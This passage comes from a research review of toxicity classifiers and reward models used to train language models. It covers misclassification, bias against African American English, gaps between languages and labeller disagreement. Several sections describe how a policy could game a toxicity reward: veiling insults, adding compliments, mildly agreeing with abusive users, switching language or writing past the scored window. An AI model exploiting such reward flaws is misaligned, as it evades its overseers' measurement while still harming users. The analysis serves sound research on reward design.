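| ToxiGen (implicit, machine-written) | 1.2% | 75.4% | 7.2% | 51.9% |
| SBIC (implicit, human-written) | 21.8% | 55.0% | 12.9% | 25.1% |

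Perspective missed three quarters of the hateful sentences in ToxiGen, but it scored a randomly chosen hateful sentence above a randomly chosen harmless one 83% of the time. Many of the missed sentences must therefore have scored above most harmless ones but below the cut-off.

A filter with that cut-off would let all the missed sentences through, but reinforcement learning would use the differences between their scores. Suppose a veiled insult has a toxicity score of 0.30, an open one 0.95 and a harmless reply 0.05. If the reward is one minus the score and β = 0.1, training would make the veiled insult 12 times rarer relative to the harmless reply, and the open one about 8,100 times rarer. The policy would produce fewer insults of both kinds, but most of the remaining ones would be veiled.

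To see which words caused the errors, Hartmann and colleagues masked words in misclassified sentences and measured how the scores changed. In harmless HateXplain posts, the words that raised Perspective's score most included "gay", "loser" and "coward". In hateful ToxiGen sentences, words such as "lucky", "health" and "brave" lowered the scores from various services. A model trained on such scores could therefore gain reward by adding a compliment to a hostile sentence without changing its meaning.

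They also sorted a sample of the errors by cause. Slurs in harmless text accounted for 23% of Perspective's false positives and dialect for 5%. Only 6% were neutral sentences flagged because of an identity term, compared with 27% for Microsoft's service, which suggests that Jigsaw's work on this bias had some effect. The coders judged another 13% of the supposed false positives to be hateful, so some of the errors are in the datasets' labels.

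### How Jigsaw built and supplied the score

In their 2026 review of research on Perspective, Hartmann and colleagues describe several faults that come from its design rather than from particular words. They did not test how these faults affect a language model in training, so one can only infer the effects.

Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as a rude or unreasonable one that is likely to make someone leave. According to the review, labellers could mark a comment as toxic if it met only one of these conditions. Friendly swearing could then count as toxic because it is rude, even if it drives nobody away, and so could a calm correction that might make someone leave. A policy trained on such labels would probably learn to avoid both, including corrections that users need but don't want to hear. Detoxify may have less of this problem, because the label options that Unitary lists combine the two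 conditions.

The review also questions whether rudeness drives people away, citing an experiment in which removing toxic posts from people's social media feeds reduced the time they spent there.

Perspective also scores text without its context. Wu and colleagues computed the reward from the policy's output alone, so the reply "Yes, they all are" could earn full reward even if it answered a question about whether everyone in some group was a criminal. A reply explaining why an insult was hurtful could lose reward for quoting it. Training could therefore teach a policy to agree with abusive users in mild words.

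Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of a text, a limit missing from Jigsaw's documentation. *PolygloToxicityPrompts* (2024) used one score per prompt for prompts of up to 20 kilobytes, the service's maximum. If the limit applied, the score for a 20-kilobyte English prompt depended on about 2.5% of the text.

If a policy writes long answers, anything after roughly the first 90 words would not change a whole-output reward. Wu and colleagues' sentence reward would also stop working there, because beyond 501 characters the score is the same before and after each new sentence. Every later sentence therefore gets a reward of zero, whether it is kind or abusive. What the policy learned from its openings might carry over to the rest of the answer, but the reward would not measure whether it did. This limit probably did not affect Wu and colleagues' results, because their outputs stopped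 at 48 tokens, or about 200 characters.

Finally, the score is easy to misread as the percentage of people who would judge a text toxic. *The Content Moderator's Dilemma* (2024) interprets 0.8 as around 80% of users, but Hartmann and colleagues say the score does not measure agreement. They also say that Jigsaw normalised the scores on a dataset in which half the comments were toxic. If a score of 0.8 means an 80% probability that a comment is toxic on such a dataset, it means a probability of only 17% on a site where 5% of comments are toxic.

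This error would not affect a policy trained on log-odds, because changing the assumed share of toxic comments shifts every text's log-odds by the same amount, and training depends only on differences between the texts' rewards. If the reward were one minus the score, changing the assumed share would change those differences.

### What policies learned from Perspective

*Quark* (Lu, Welleck and colleagues, 2022) used Perspective's scores to train GPT-2 large to write less toxic text. The method, also called Quark, has the model continue prompts and sorts the continuations into five equal groups by score. It then adds a token marking the group to each prompt and trains the model to reproduce the continuations, with a KL penalty, so that the model learns what text in each group looks like. At test time, the model receives the token for the least toxic group. Lu and colleagues also trained a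 PPO model for comparison.

The table shows the results of Lu and colleagues beside those of Wu and colleagues, who started from the same language model. Both groups took the highest toxicity score for each prompt and averaged these across prompts, but Lu and colleagues sampled 25 continuations per prompt and Wu and colleagues sampled only four, so their toxicity scores are not comparable.

| Experiment | Model | Toxicity score | Perplexity | Distinct word pairs |
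| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lu and colleagues | untrained | 0.527 | 11.31 | 0.85 |
| | PPO | 0.218 | 14.27 | 0.80 |
| | Quark | 0.196 | 12.47 | 0.80 |
| Wu and colleagues | untrained | 0.192 | 9.58 | 0.947 |
| | PPO, whole-output reward | 0.130 | 11.75 | 0.943 |
| | PPO, sentence reward | 0.081 | 9.77 | 0.949 |

Training lowered the toxicity score in both experiments with little loss of fluency or variety. For Quark, the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation fell from 52% to 3.5%. The toxicity score also fell from 0.572 to 0.193 on story-writing prompts, which the model had not seen in training.

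The size of Lu and colleagues' improvement is uncertain because they took the untrained model's scores from an earlier paper and scored their own models between January and May 2022. Jigsaw retrained Perspective over the years without giving the versions separate names. A study cited in the 2026 review by Hartmann and colleagues rescored the RealToxicityPrompts dataset with a later version and found 49% fewer toxic prompts. Part of the fall from 0.527 to 0.196 may therefore come from a change in the classifier.

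Human ratings avoid this problem. Lu and colleagues showed people pairs of continuations and asked which was less rude or disrespectful. On the RealToxicityPrompts test prompts, people chose Quark's text in 21% of pairs and the original GPT-2's in 7%, and had no preference in the other 72%. Many ties are to be expected, since most of GPT-2's continuations were already harmless. People also chose Quark's text somewhat more often as more fluent and more relevant.

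Perspective scored Quark's text as less toxic than PPO's on these prompts, but people judging toxicity preferred each in 12% of pairs. On the story prompts, they preferred Quark in 15% of pairs and PPO in 8%. Wu and colleagues report no human ratings for their toxicity experiment, so it is unclear whether readers would notice the sentence reward's advantage.

Lu and colleagues also tried training only on the least toxic fifth of the continuations. On their validation prompts, this cut the toxicity score from 0.194 to 0.115, so a developer choosing a model by that score alone would have picked this one. But perplexity rose from 12.72 to 21.92, and the measure of distinct word pairs fell from 0.79 to 0.43. Lu and colleagues suspect the model had overfitted to the texts in that group.

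### Less hostile or more careful with words

A policy can lower its toxicity score by expressing less hostility or by avoiding words and topics that Perspective scores as toxic. The human ratings show that Quark's text became less rude, but they don't show how. If a model stops mentioning gay people, it also stops insulting them, and someone comparing two short texts has no reason to notice the omission. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that their trained models inherit Perspective's biases, but they did not measure how much those biases changed the text.

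Perplexity and the number of distinct word pairs also don't show whether a model avoids certain identity terms or subjects. Leaving out a rare identity term may even lower perplexity, and a model can use many different word pairs while avoiding a whole subject.

A more direct test would count how often identity terms and swear words appear in harmless text before and after training. Harmless uses should stay about as common if the policy has become less hostile, but fall if it has learned to avoid the words. Abusive uses should fall in either case. The test needs prompts that invite harmless uses, such as a request for a story about two husbands or a reply to someone who quotes an insult.

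Developers can also check the model's probabilities without generating text. For a minimal pair such as "My neighbour is a gay man" and "My neighbour is a tall man", they can compare the trained model's preference between the two sentences with the reference model's. If the preference shifts away from the sentence that mentions a gay person across many such pairs, training has made the model less likely to mention gay people, even in sentences that aren't hostile.

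Checking whether veiled hostility remains would require people to rate outputs that contain no swear words or slurs, preferably replies to prompts like those in ToxiGen. A rise in hostility among these outputs would not by itself show that the policy had learned to express hostility without such words, because training might only have removed the openly hostile texts. The useful measure is the number of veiled insults per thousand outputs, including outputs with swear words or slurs.

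A second classifier would help only if it made different mistakes. *The Content Moderator's Dilemma* found that Perspective's scores on tweets had a correlation of 0.85 with Detoxify's and 0.72 with those of OpenAI's moderation service. Detoxify was trained on data that Jigsaw released, so it probably shares some of Perspective's errors and would make a poor independent check.

### The case that the scores are good enough

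Perspective does well on ordinary comments. In the 2025 audit, a randomly chosen toxic comment from Civil Comments scored higher than a harmless one 97% of the time. *Characterization of Political Polarized Users Attacked by Language Toxicity on Twitter* (2024) cites earlier work in which the scores matched human ratings well, especially for highly toxic comments. In HateCheck, Perspective was about 80% accurate for each of the seven groups in the test, while one of the BERT classifiers did far worse on sentences about women. Lu and colleagues' human ratings also moved in the same direction as Perspective's scores. A reward based on Perspective probably works for stopping a model from producing open abuse.

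The Civil Comments result is less impressive than it looks because Jigsaw itself had the comments labelled, with wording close to Perspective's definition of toxicity, and the audit kept only comments on which all the labellers agreed. Perspective can match human judgements poorly on less familiar material. The 2026 review cites a study of tweets by members of the US Congress in which Perspective's best F1 score against human judgements of incivility was 0.33.

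Average agreement also becomes less relevant as training succeeds. Suppose Perspective flags 3.3% of harmless outputs and 79% of toxic ones, as it did on Civil Comments. If 10% of a model's outputs are toxic, about 27% of the flagged outputs are false positives. If training cuts the toxic share to 0.3% and the error rates stay the same, 93% of the flagged outputs are false positives. In practice that share might be lower, but that would be because the policy had also learned to stop writing some of the harmless text that Perspective flags.

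## Dialect: how African American English is scored and what a policy can learn from it

A harmless sentence can also get a high toxicity score because of its dialect. Most of the research concerns African American English (AAE), which many, but not all, African Americans speak. AAE has its own grammar and sound system. For example, "She at the library studying" is grammatical in AAE without "is". Some researchers call the dialect African American Language or African American Vernacular English, and most compare it with mainstream or "white-aligned" American English.

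*The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) reports that Perspective scored "I saw him yesterday" at 6% toxicity and "I saw his ass yesterday", which AAE speakers understand as harmless, at 95%. With log-odds as the reward and β = 1, training would make the second sentence about 300 times rarer relative to the first.

### How often classifiers flag AAE

To compare dialects on a large scale, Sap and colleagues sorted tweets with a statistical model that Blodgett and colleagues had built in 2016. The model was built from about 60 million tweets with known locations and census figures on the race and ethnicity of local residents. It learned which words were associated with which population and used them to estimate how much of a new tweet's language was AAE. Sap and colleagues counted a tweet as AAE if the estimate was above 80%. The estimate depends on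 vocabulary, so it gives some indication of how a person writes but doesn't establish the person's race.

They then trained classifiers on two collections of labelled tweets. For the first, researchers had searched Twitter for terms from a hate-speech lexicon, and paid workers had labelled 24,783 of the results as hate speech, offensive or neither. Among held-out tweets not labelled offensive, the classifier marked 46% of the AAE tweets as offensive, compared with 9% of the white-aligned ones. In the second collection, of about 100,000 tweets, the corresponding rates for "abusive" were 26% and 4.5%. The second classifier made the opposite error more often on white-aligned tweets. It classified 30.5% of those labelled abusive, hateful or spam as normal, compared with 4.2% of the AAE ones.

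Despite its false positives, the first classifier was more accurate on AAE tweets (94.3%) than on white-aligned tweets (87.5%). It could have had both that many false positives and 94.3% accuracy on AAE tweets only if at most about 12% of those tweets had a label other than "offensive". A developer who compared accuracy by dialect would have concluded that the classifier worked better for AAE.

The way the researchers collected the tweets helps explain this. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, point out that some of the lexicon's terms are common in AAE, so the search returned too many AAE tweets, often containing words the labellers considered offensive. Davidson had helped build that collection. The classifier learned an association that held in the collected tweets but not in ordinary AAE, much as earlier classifiers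 did with the word "gay" in Wikipedia comments.

Sap and colleagues also ran the first classifier on tweets not selected for offensive words. It gave AAE tweets an average 38.7% probability of being offensive, compared with 18.5% for white-aligned tweets. In tweets from people who had reported their race in a survey, the averages were 20.0% for African American authors and 13.5% for white authors. So the gap doesn't depend entirely on the dialect detector. It should be smaller in the survey data, because African Americans don't always write in AAE.

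Davidson and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the words and short phrases in each of five collections, including the two that Sap and colleagues used. They then ran all five classifiers on 1.1 million tweets from users who mostly wrote in AAE ("black-aligned") and 14.5 million from users who mostly wrote in white-aligned English. The table names each collection by its creators and gives the share of tweets that received each label.

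| Training collection | Predicted label | Black-aligned | White-aligned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Waseem and Hovy | sexism | 8.3% | 4.8% |
| Waseem | sexism | 2.3% | 1.2% |
| Davidson and others, 2017 | offensive | 17.3% | 6.5% |
| Davidson and others, 2017 | hate speech | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| Golbeck and others | harassment | 3.2% | 2.3% |
| Founta and others | abusive | 17.8% | 8.0% |
| Founta and others | hateful | 11.1% | 6.1% |

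Part of the gap comes from single words. An in-group form of the n-word, ending in "-a", appeared in 2.25% of the black-aligned tweets and 0.15% of the white-aligned ones. The Founta classifier labeled 91% of the black-aligned tweets containing the word and 93% of the white-aligned ones as hateful. At these rates, the word alone accounts for about 1.9 points of the classifier's 5-point gap in "hateful" labels. African Americans typically use this form innocuously, so a policy trained on such a score would lose reward for ordinary speech.

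Comparing tweets that share a keyword usually narrowed the gap but did not always remove it. Among tweets with the word "bitch", the Founta classifier marked 7.4% of the black-aligned ones as hateful and 2.7% of the white-aligned ones. Other words in those tweets may explain the difference. Neither research team had human judgements of which tweets in the large samples were abusive, so they couldn't rule out a difference in content. Sap and colleagues say they assumed that the average tweet is equally toxic in both dialects.

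### Perspective, Detoxify and sentiment tools

The gap is harder to see in Perspective's scores for ordinary tweets. Sap and colleagues found a correlation of 0.31 between AAE and Perspective's toxicity score in the first labelled collection and 0.45 in the second. In random tweets it was only 0.06, so dialect accounted for well under 1% of the variation in scores. This is mildly reassuring for a moderator but less so for someone using the score as a reward, because the correlation was measured across unrelated tweets, whereas training compares different answers to the same prompt. A few phrasings with very large score gaps, such as "his ass", can matter a great deal in training.

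In *How AI Fails*, Ghimire (2025) tested toxic-bert, a Unitary model trained on Jigsaw's Wikipedia comments, on 10,000 tweets in African American English (AAE) and 10,000 in mainstream English. The average toxicity score was 0.28 for AAE and 0.15 for mainstream English. The median for AAE was only about 0.05, so a minority of tweets with high scores raised the average. Ghimire did not match the tweets for content and assumed that all 20,000 were harmless, so differences in swearing or real abuse could explain some of the gap.

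Sentiment classifiers may have the same fault. Resende, Nery and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive View of the Biases of Toxicity and Sentiment Analysis Methods*, tested Perspective, Detoxify and three sentiment tools on YouTube and Twitter text and on two collections of spoken interviews. They found bias against AAE expressions in most of the methods. Because the tests included speech, they show that the problem isn't confined to the slang and spelling of social media.

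### Telling labellers about the dialect

If labellers misread AAE, more information about it should change their labels. Sap and colleagues tested this with 1,351 tweets from the two labelled collections. One group of workers saw only the tweet, a second also saw its estimated dialect, and a third was told the author's likely race. Each tweet got five ratings in each condition. The table gives the share of "yes" answers for AAE tweets.

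| What the workers saw | Could offend anyone | Offends you |
| --- | --- | --- |
| tweet only | 42.5% | 26.9% |
| tweet and dialect | 33.1% | 23.2% |
| tweet and author's likely race | 30.1% | 18.0% |

Both kinds of information significantly reduced the first figure, but only information about race significantly reduced the second. So at least some of the toxicity in the original labels came from how people read the tweets.

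The experiment probably overstates the effect of dialect information by itself. The instructions also told workers that certain words are usually less toxic when a minority uses them and, in the race condition, gave examples of harmless tweets by Black authors. Workers may have been following these instructions, or avoiding answers that could make them look prejudiced, as Sap and colleagues acknowledge. About three quarters of the workers were white, and labellers' own attitudes can also affect such ratings. Changing the labels is still useful to someone building a reward, whether the workers understood AAE better or applied a clearer rule.

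### Gaps between languages

Perspective also scores the same content differently in different languages. Hartmann and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which an abusive Hindi word scored 0.10 and the same insult in English scored 0.97. Nogara, Pierri and colleagues (2023), in *Toxic Bias*, machine-translated 10,000 German tweets about COVID-19 vaccines into English and scored both versions. The German versions, by contrast, typically scored higher than the English ones, with a median difference of 0.085. At Perspective's recommended threshold of 0.7, a moderator would have removed ten times more tweets using the German scores than using the English ones. Italian tweets scored almost the same as their translations.

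Even if machine translation softens insults, that can't explain why Nogara and colleagues also found higher scores for German Wikipedia summaries than for English ones. Ten values, each repeated to eight decimal places, made up more than a tenth of the scores for tweets from German-speaking countries, while scores in other languages varied smoothly. No particular words or letters explained the repeated values, which look like a fault in the classifier.

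Identity terms can affect scores very differently across languages. AlgorithmWatch's *Automated moderation tool from Google* reports that a short statement in which someone introduces his story "as a gay man" scored 30% in English, 71% in German and 5% in French.

Perspective could miss a particular Hindi insult and still be too strict with ordinary Hindi sentences. *Aya Model* (2024), a paper on a multilingual language model, translated harmless English sentence openings into other languages. Perspective marked about 5% more of the openings as toxic in German, Hindi, Korean and Portuguese than in the other languages. The paper attributes this to changes in Perspective over time, though that doesn't explain why those four languages stood out. *From One to Many* (2024) ran a smaller test with 50 hateful sentences from Vidgen and colleagues' dataset. On average, the sentences scored higher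 in German and Portuguese than in English, and 34 of the 50 scored higher in Portuguese.

Newer systems still have large gaps between languages. In *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026) tested five openly available systems, from a keyword list to two recent guard models, in eleven languages. They used sentences that look alike but differ in whether they do harm. In 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language, the system distinguished harmful sentences from harmless ones less well than individual native speakers did. More capable systems did better in nine languages but stayed near chance in Arabic and in Hindi written with Latin letters, so the gap between the best and worst languages grew.

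They also warn against comparing false positives alone. A system that flags almost nothing in a language produces few false positives there, but it also fails to protect speakers of that language from abuse.

When a classifier's score is used as a reward, a constant difference in scores between languages cancels out if every possible reply is in the same language. The difference matters when the policy can choose the language, for example with a bilingual user, because it can then gain reward by switching from German to English or by putting an insult in Hindi. The repeated German scores are also a problem because replies with identical scores provide no training signal.

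A dialect gap is harder to avoid because a writer can move from African American English to mainstream English by changing one word. The policy can therefore lower its toxicity score while still writing in English about the same subject.

### What detoxification did to language models

The best evidence that biased toxicity labels can change a language model comes from Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*. They applied four detoxification methods to GPT-2 medium:

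- DAPT continued the model's training on harmless comments.
- PPLM used a toxicity classifier to adjust the model's internal state as it wrote.
- GeDi combined the model's probability for each next token with probabilities from a smaller model trained on toxicity data.
- Filtering was best-of-N sampling on a toxicity score, with N = 10.

None of the four is reinforcement learning, but all of them depended on labels from Civil Comments. Xu and colleagues removed comments that between 10% and 50% of labellers had marked "toxic", which excluded the most disputed cases.

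They first measured perplexity on existing tweets. For dialect, they used AAE tweets that people had rewritten in mainstream English, so the two versions had roughly the same meaning. They used Perspective to separate toxic from harmless tweets. Another test set had 1,000 harmless tweets with words for minority groups, such as "gay" or "Muslim". They did not measure perplexity for filtering, because filtering leaves the model's own probabilities unchanged.

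Detoxification sharply raised perplexity on toxic text, as intended, but it also raised perplexity on harmless text. That increase was larger for AAE and for tweets mentioning minorities than for mainstream English. PPLM multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on harmless mainstream tweets and by 4.3 on harmless tweets mentioning minorities.

The gap grew as detoxification became stronger. Xu and colleagues varied ω, which controls GeDi's strength. Perplexity was about three times as high on AAE as on mainstream English when ω was zero, and almost 400 times as high at the strongest setting they plotted. Since perplexity is the exponential of the average surprisal per token, the extra surprisal of AAE rose from about 1.1 to 6 nats per token.

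This is close to what the optimal-policy formula predicts for reinforcement learning. GeDi raises the probability that the text is non-toxic to the power ω, and a reward of ln p raises it to the power 1/β, so a larger ω corresponds to a weaker KL penalty. But GeDi makes the adjustment at every token, whereas the reward usually applies once to the finished text. The figure of 400 also comes from a method that can badly damage the model's probabilities. Perplexity was nearly infinite at GeDi's default strength, so Xu and colleagues used a much weaker setting in their main comparison. The direction of the effect probably carries over to reinforcement learning better than its size does.

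Perplexity doesn't show how well a model responds to someone writing in AAE, so crowdworkers also judged the text the models produced. Each model was given the first half of 50 tweets in each dialect and generated 30 more tokens. Three workers compared each detoxified continuation with one from the original GPT-2. All four detoxification methods reduced toxicity, but the text was consistently worse after AAE prompts, especially at staying on topic. Workers preferred GeDi's text for topicality only half as often after AAE prompts as after mainstream ones. A model like this could force AAE speakers to switch dialects to get a relevant answer.

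Xu and colleagues blame two faults in the data. Labellers unfamiliar with AAE mark it as toxic too often, and many genuinely toxic comments are about minorities, so a classifier learns to associate both AAE and discussion of minorities with toxicity. Style may also contribute, because the methods were trained on news comments, and tweets in AAE probably differ from these more than tweets in mainstream English do. Continuing a model's training on a random sample of comments, including toxic ones, would help show how much of the damage comes from the labels.

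In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021), filtering a model's training data by toxicity score also increased the dialect gap. *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) concludes that current techniques can still suppress legitimate dialect and expressions of identity.

### Do learned reward models have the same bias?

Chatbot developers commonly use reward models that learn from people's choices between two replies. These models need no toxicity labels, but they could still learn to score African American English lower if the people choosing disliked it, or if the training data contained very little of it.

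*Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 publicly available reward models on 1,843 prompts from RewardBench, a standard test in which each prompt has a better and a worse reply. Software translated the prompts and replies into African American English, first with ten rules for grammar and then with ten rules for spelling words as people pronounce them. A reward model is accurate on a prompt if it scores the better reply higher.

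All 17 models were less accurate in AAE. Accuracy fell by 4 percentage points on average and by 7 at most, and 12 of the drops were statistically significant. When someone asked in mainstream English for a partner's iPhone PIN, one model correctly gave a refusal the higher score, but after translation into AAE it gave the higher score to a reply that provided the PIN. A policy trained on such scores could become less safe for AAE speakers, even if it never wrote anything offensive.

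That risk is clearest for a chatbot that replies in AAE, because the accuracy test translated both the prompts and the replies into AAE. Many chatbots answer in mainstream English whatever the user's dialect, and the test doesn't show how accurately a reward model ranks those answers.

Mire and colleagues then kept the prompt fixed and compared the scores of the same reply in the two dialects. All 17 models scored the mainstream English reply higher on average, even when the prompt was in AAE. The effect size, which is the average difference in score divided by its standard deviation, ranged from 0.34 to 0.85 for AAE prompts and from 0.39 to 0.96 for mainstream prompts. The user's dialect made little difference, so training on these rewards would favour mainstream English for everyone.

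Whether that is a fault depends partly on what users want. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which AAE speakers rated a chatbot that used AAE as less trustworthy and less suited to its role than one that used mainstream English. The accuracy result is more clearly a fault, because few users would want a worse reply to score higher when they write in their own dialect.

### Why translated and human-written texts give different results

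The models' preference for mainstream English was much weaker on texts written by people. Mire and colleagues collected 2,365 pairs, most of them AAE tweets with mainstream versions written by people, and scored them with the same 17 models. In the table, a positive effect size means a preference for mainstream English.

| | Machine-translated pairs | Human-written pairs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Material | chatbot prompts and replies | mostly tweets |
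| Prompt given to the reward model | yes | empty |
| Models preferring mainstream English | 17 | 6 |
| Models preferring AAE | 0 | 9 |
| No significant preference | 0 | 2 |
| Range of effect sizes | 0.44 to 1.03 | −0.65 to 0.34 |

The translations may account for some of the difference. AAE-speaking linguistics students rated the pronunciation rules on social media texts, giving them 4.69 out of 5 for preserving meaning but only 3.01 for sounding natural. One translated reply asked the user to "uploat" some test results. A reward model might score that reply lower because "uploat" looks like a typing error, whatever the model had learned about AAE.

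The kind of text matters too. A chatbot's explanation of blood tests is usually formal, so AAE spelling stands out, while a tweet can be informal in either dialect. Mire and colleagues still trust the translated data more than the human-written pairs, because the human-written pairs had no prompts and reward models normally score replies to prompts. They accept that the translations contain mistakes.

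The AAE version was also the rewrite in the machine-translated pairs but the original in most of the human-written pairs. In both cases, more models preferred the original version. A rewrite can lose rhythm or add awkward wording, so part of the apparent dialect preference may be a preference for unaltered text. To settle this, researchers would need people who speak both dialects to write replies to the same prompts from scratch.

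Mire and colleagues also measured whether scores fell as texts became more typical of AAE. In the human-written data, scores fell for nine of the 17 models, which gives some support to the result from the translations. But this measure compares texts on different topics, so a reward model that gives lower scores to certain topics could appear to penalize AAE.

### Rewards that change with the task

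*The Dialect Tax* (Yang, 2026) makes a uniform penalty on AAE even less plausible. Yang tested ten reward models with 3 billion to 70 billion parameters. The models first scored single tokens as answers to the question "What, in one word or subword, is the greatest thing ever?" Tokens found only in the dialect texts, such as "wanna" and "lil", scored higher on average than tokens found only in mainstream texts, such as "Calculate" and "regardless". This held for AAE and for the four other dialects tested.

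This shows that the reward models don't penalize every dialect word. But it is weak evidence that they favor AAE, because an informal word may just be a less strange answer to that question than "regardless".

Yang then gave the reward models whole reasoning problems, with each question in AAE or mainstream English and the same correct answer for both versions. Eight of the ten models scored the two versions significantly differently. On average, scores were higher for mainstream English in algorithm problems, higher for AAE in logic and planning problems, and not significantly different in mathematics. All these effects were small, at most a quarter of a standard deviation.

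Closely related reward models could also differ in which dialect they scored higher. One built on a base version of Llama 8B, an open language model, scored mainstream English 0.41 points higher than AAE on average. Another from the same developer, built on a version trained to follow instructions, scored AAE 0.19 points higher.

This second test varied only the prompt. A constant penalty for the user's dialect applies equally to every reply, so even a consistent gap would not have taught a policy to change its own dialect. Mire and colleagues compared the same reply in two dialects, which is more relevant to what a policy would learn to write. Yang's results still show that a reward model's average gap on one set of tasks may not hold on another.

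### From scores to a policy's dialect

No published experiment seems to have measured a policy's dialect before and after reinforcement learning on a toxicity score. Xu and colleagues detoxified language models by other methods, while Yang, like Mire and colleagues, scored existing texts without training a policy. Mire and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Ryan and colleagues, which found that training on human preferences affected several global varieties of English differently, but that training did not use a toxicity score. The claim that training on a toxicity score makes a policy write less AAE is an inference from the scores, the optimal-policy formula and the results for other detoxification methods.

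The inference is reasonable if two conditions hold. First, the classifier must score AAE worse than mainstream English when both express the same thing. The "his ass" example meets this condition, but much of the large-scale evidence compares tweets with different content. Second, the policy must sometimes write AAE during training. Otherwise, there is little AAE for the reward to penalize directly.

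The second condition may often fail with prompts in mainstream English. Yang found that nine language models, before any training as assistants, had an average loss about 0.56 nats per token higher on questions in AAE than on the same questions in mainstream English. A gap of that size would make the AAE version about 70,000 times less likely over 20 tokens. A prompt in AAE should make an AAE reply much more likely, so the dialect of the training prompts could determine whether a biased score has any effect.

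A policy might also keep AAE grammar and drop only the words that raise its toxicity score. The dialect detector used in most of this research relies on vocabulary, including words that classifiers associate with abuse, so a fall in swearing could register as a fall in AAE. The minimal-pair test suggested earlier for identity terms would avoid this problem. It could use pairs such as "She at the library studying" and "She is at the library studying" after prompts in each dialect.

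The test would need a second policy, trained to the same KL on a reward that scores the two dialects alike. Reinforcement learning tends to make a model's output less varied, and AAE starts out less likely than mainstream English, so it could become rarer even with an unbiased reward. If AAE declined equally in both policies, the toxicity score would not be the cause, and correcting the labels would not make AAE more common again.

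## Annotator disagreement: whose judgement the reward carries

People often disagree about whether a comment is toxic, whereas correcting a label assumes that one answer is right. Developers must turn these differing answers into one number before they can train a policy on it. How they do this determines how much one person's objection lowers the policy's reward.

### How much labellers disagree

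Raw agreement can make labellers look more consistent than they are. Suppose two people each mark 10% of comments as toxic and give the same answer on 90% of them. If both had answered at random at those rates, they would still have agreed on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82%. Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here κ is 0.08/0.18, or 0.44, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Each person agrees with only half of the other's "toxic" labels. Krippendorff's alpha is a related statistic that handles any number of labellers and graded ratings. It equals 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance.

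*Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) reports annotator agreement of 0.27 for the GoEmotions comments, which it calls low, and 0.46 for the hate-speech posts in HateXplain, which it calls moderate. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rated a chatbot's responses. Agreement on toxicity (alpha) was between 0.33 and 0.44 within each group examined, such as women, conservatives or Black participants, so people who share a gender, race or political leaning also disagree a great deal about toxicity.

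Some of this disagreement is about degree. Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, report that HateXplain's three labellers disagreed on 48.7% of the training posts. In 43% of the disputed test posts, every labeller chose either "hate speech" or "offensive". Those posts would count as unanimous if the labels recorded only toxic or not toxic.

### Who disagrees, and about what

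*Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021), a follow-up to the 2019 study of AAE tweets, links toxicity ratings to labellers' beliefs. In one experiment, 641 Americans rated the same 15 posts. Five were anti-Black, five were in AAE, and five contained swearing but no slurs. The higher people scored on a questionnaire about racist beliefs, the less offensive they found the anti-Black posts (correlation −0.51). Conservatives found the anti-Black posts less offensive than liberals did (−0.37) but the swearing more offensive (0.17).

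Black and white participants did not differ significantly in how offensive they found the posts in African American English (AAE). In a second experiment, with 173 people and 571 posts, conservatives rated AAE posts as more offensive and more racist than liberals did. A racially balanced pool of labellers could therefore still mark AAE as toxic too often, depending on its members' politics.

Sap and colleagues also checked whose ratings Perspective's scores resembled. On anti-Black posts, the scores correlated at 0.29 with the racism ratings of people who scored high on racist beliefs and at 0.17 with those of people who scored low. That difference just missed statistical significance, and a toxicity score isn't meant to measure racism, so this is weak evidence about what Perspective learned.

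Goyal, Rosen and colleagues (2022), in *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?*, compared labellers by identity instead. They recruited one pool of African American raters, one of LGBTQ raters and one of people who were neither. Five people from each pool rated each of 25,500 comments from the Civil Comments dataset, two thirds of them chosen because they mentioned one of the two groups. On average the pools barely differed. The odds that the third pool called a comment toxic were 0.96 times those of the LGBTQ pool, and did not differ significantly from those of the African American pool.

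Disagreements in opposite directions cancel out in the averages. On about 12% of comments, the African American pool's mean rating was at least one point higher or lower than the third pool's on a four-point scale. The LGBTQ pool's results were similar. With only five ratings per pool, chance would produce some gaps of this size. But 71% of these comments mentioned an identity, compared with about half of those on which the pools' averages matched.

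In one of the most extreme cases, four of the five raters in the third pool called "I feel the same fear for the gay members of my family" toxic, and no LGBTQ rater did. In another, all five African American raters objected to a comment complaining that a news story had left out that a killer was black and the victims white, and nobody in the third pool did. A reward learned only from the third pool would penalise the first comment but not the second.

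The problem remains with a larger and more varied pool of raters. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, had 123 Americans rate the same 350 conversations, in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies. They removed 19 raters for poor work, such as answering suspiciously fast, and kept 104 of varied age, gender and race. The crowd's majority label differed from the label given by Google's in-house safety experts on 34% of the conversations. In 30% the experts said unsafe and the crowd said safe, and in 4% the reverse. A policy trained on the crowd's majority label would have learned a more permissive standard than one trained on the experts' label.

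### From several labels to one reward

Developers usually combine the labels for each text before training the classifier. Under a majority vote, a text that two of three people label "toxic" counts as toxic, and the third person's answer is discarded. *Dealing with Disagreements* (2021) points out that majority votes can also give opposite labels to sentences with similar content, even if each labeller was consistent. Goyal and colleagues instead trained their models on the fraction of raters who chose "toxic" or "very toxic", which preserves the size of the minority but not who was in it.

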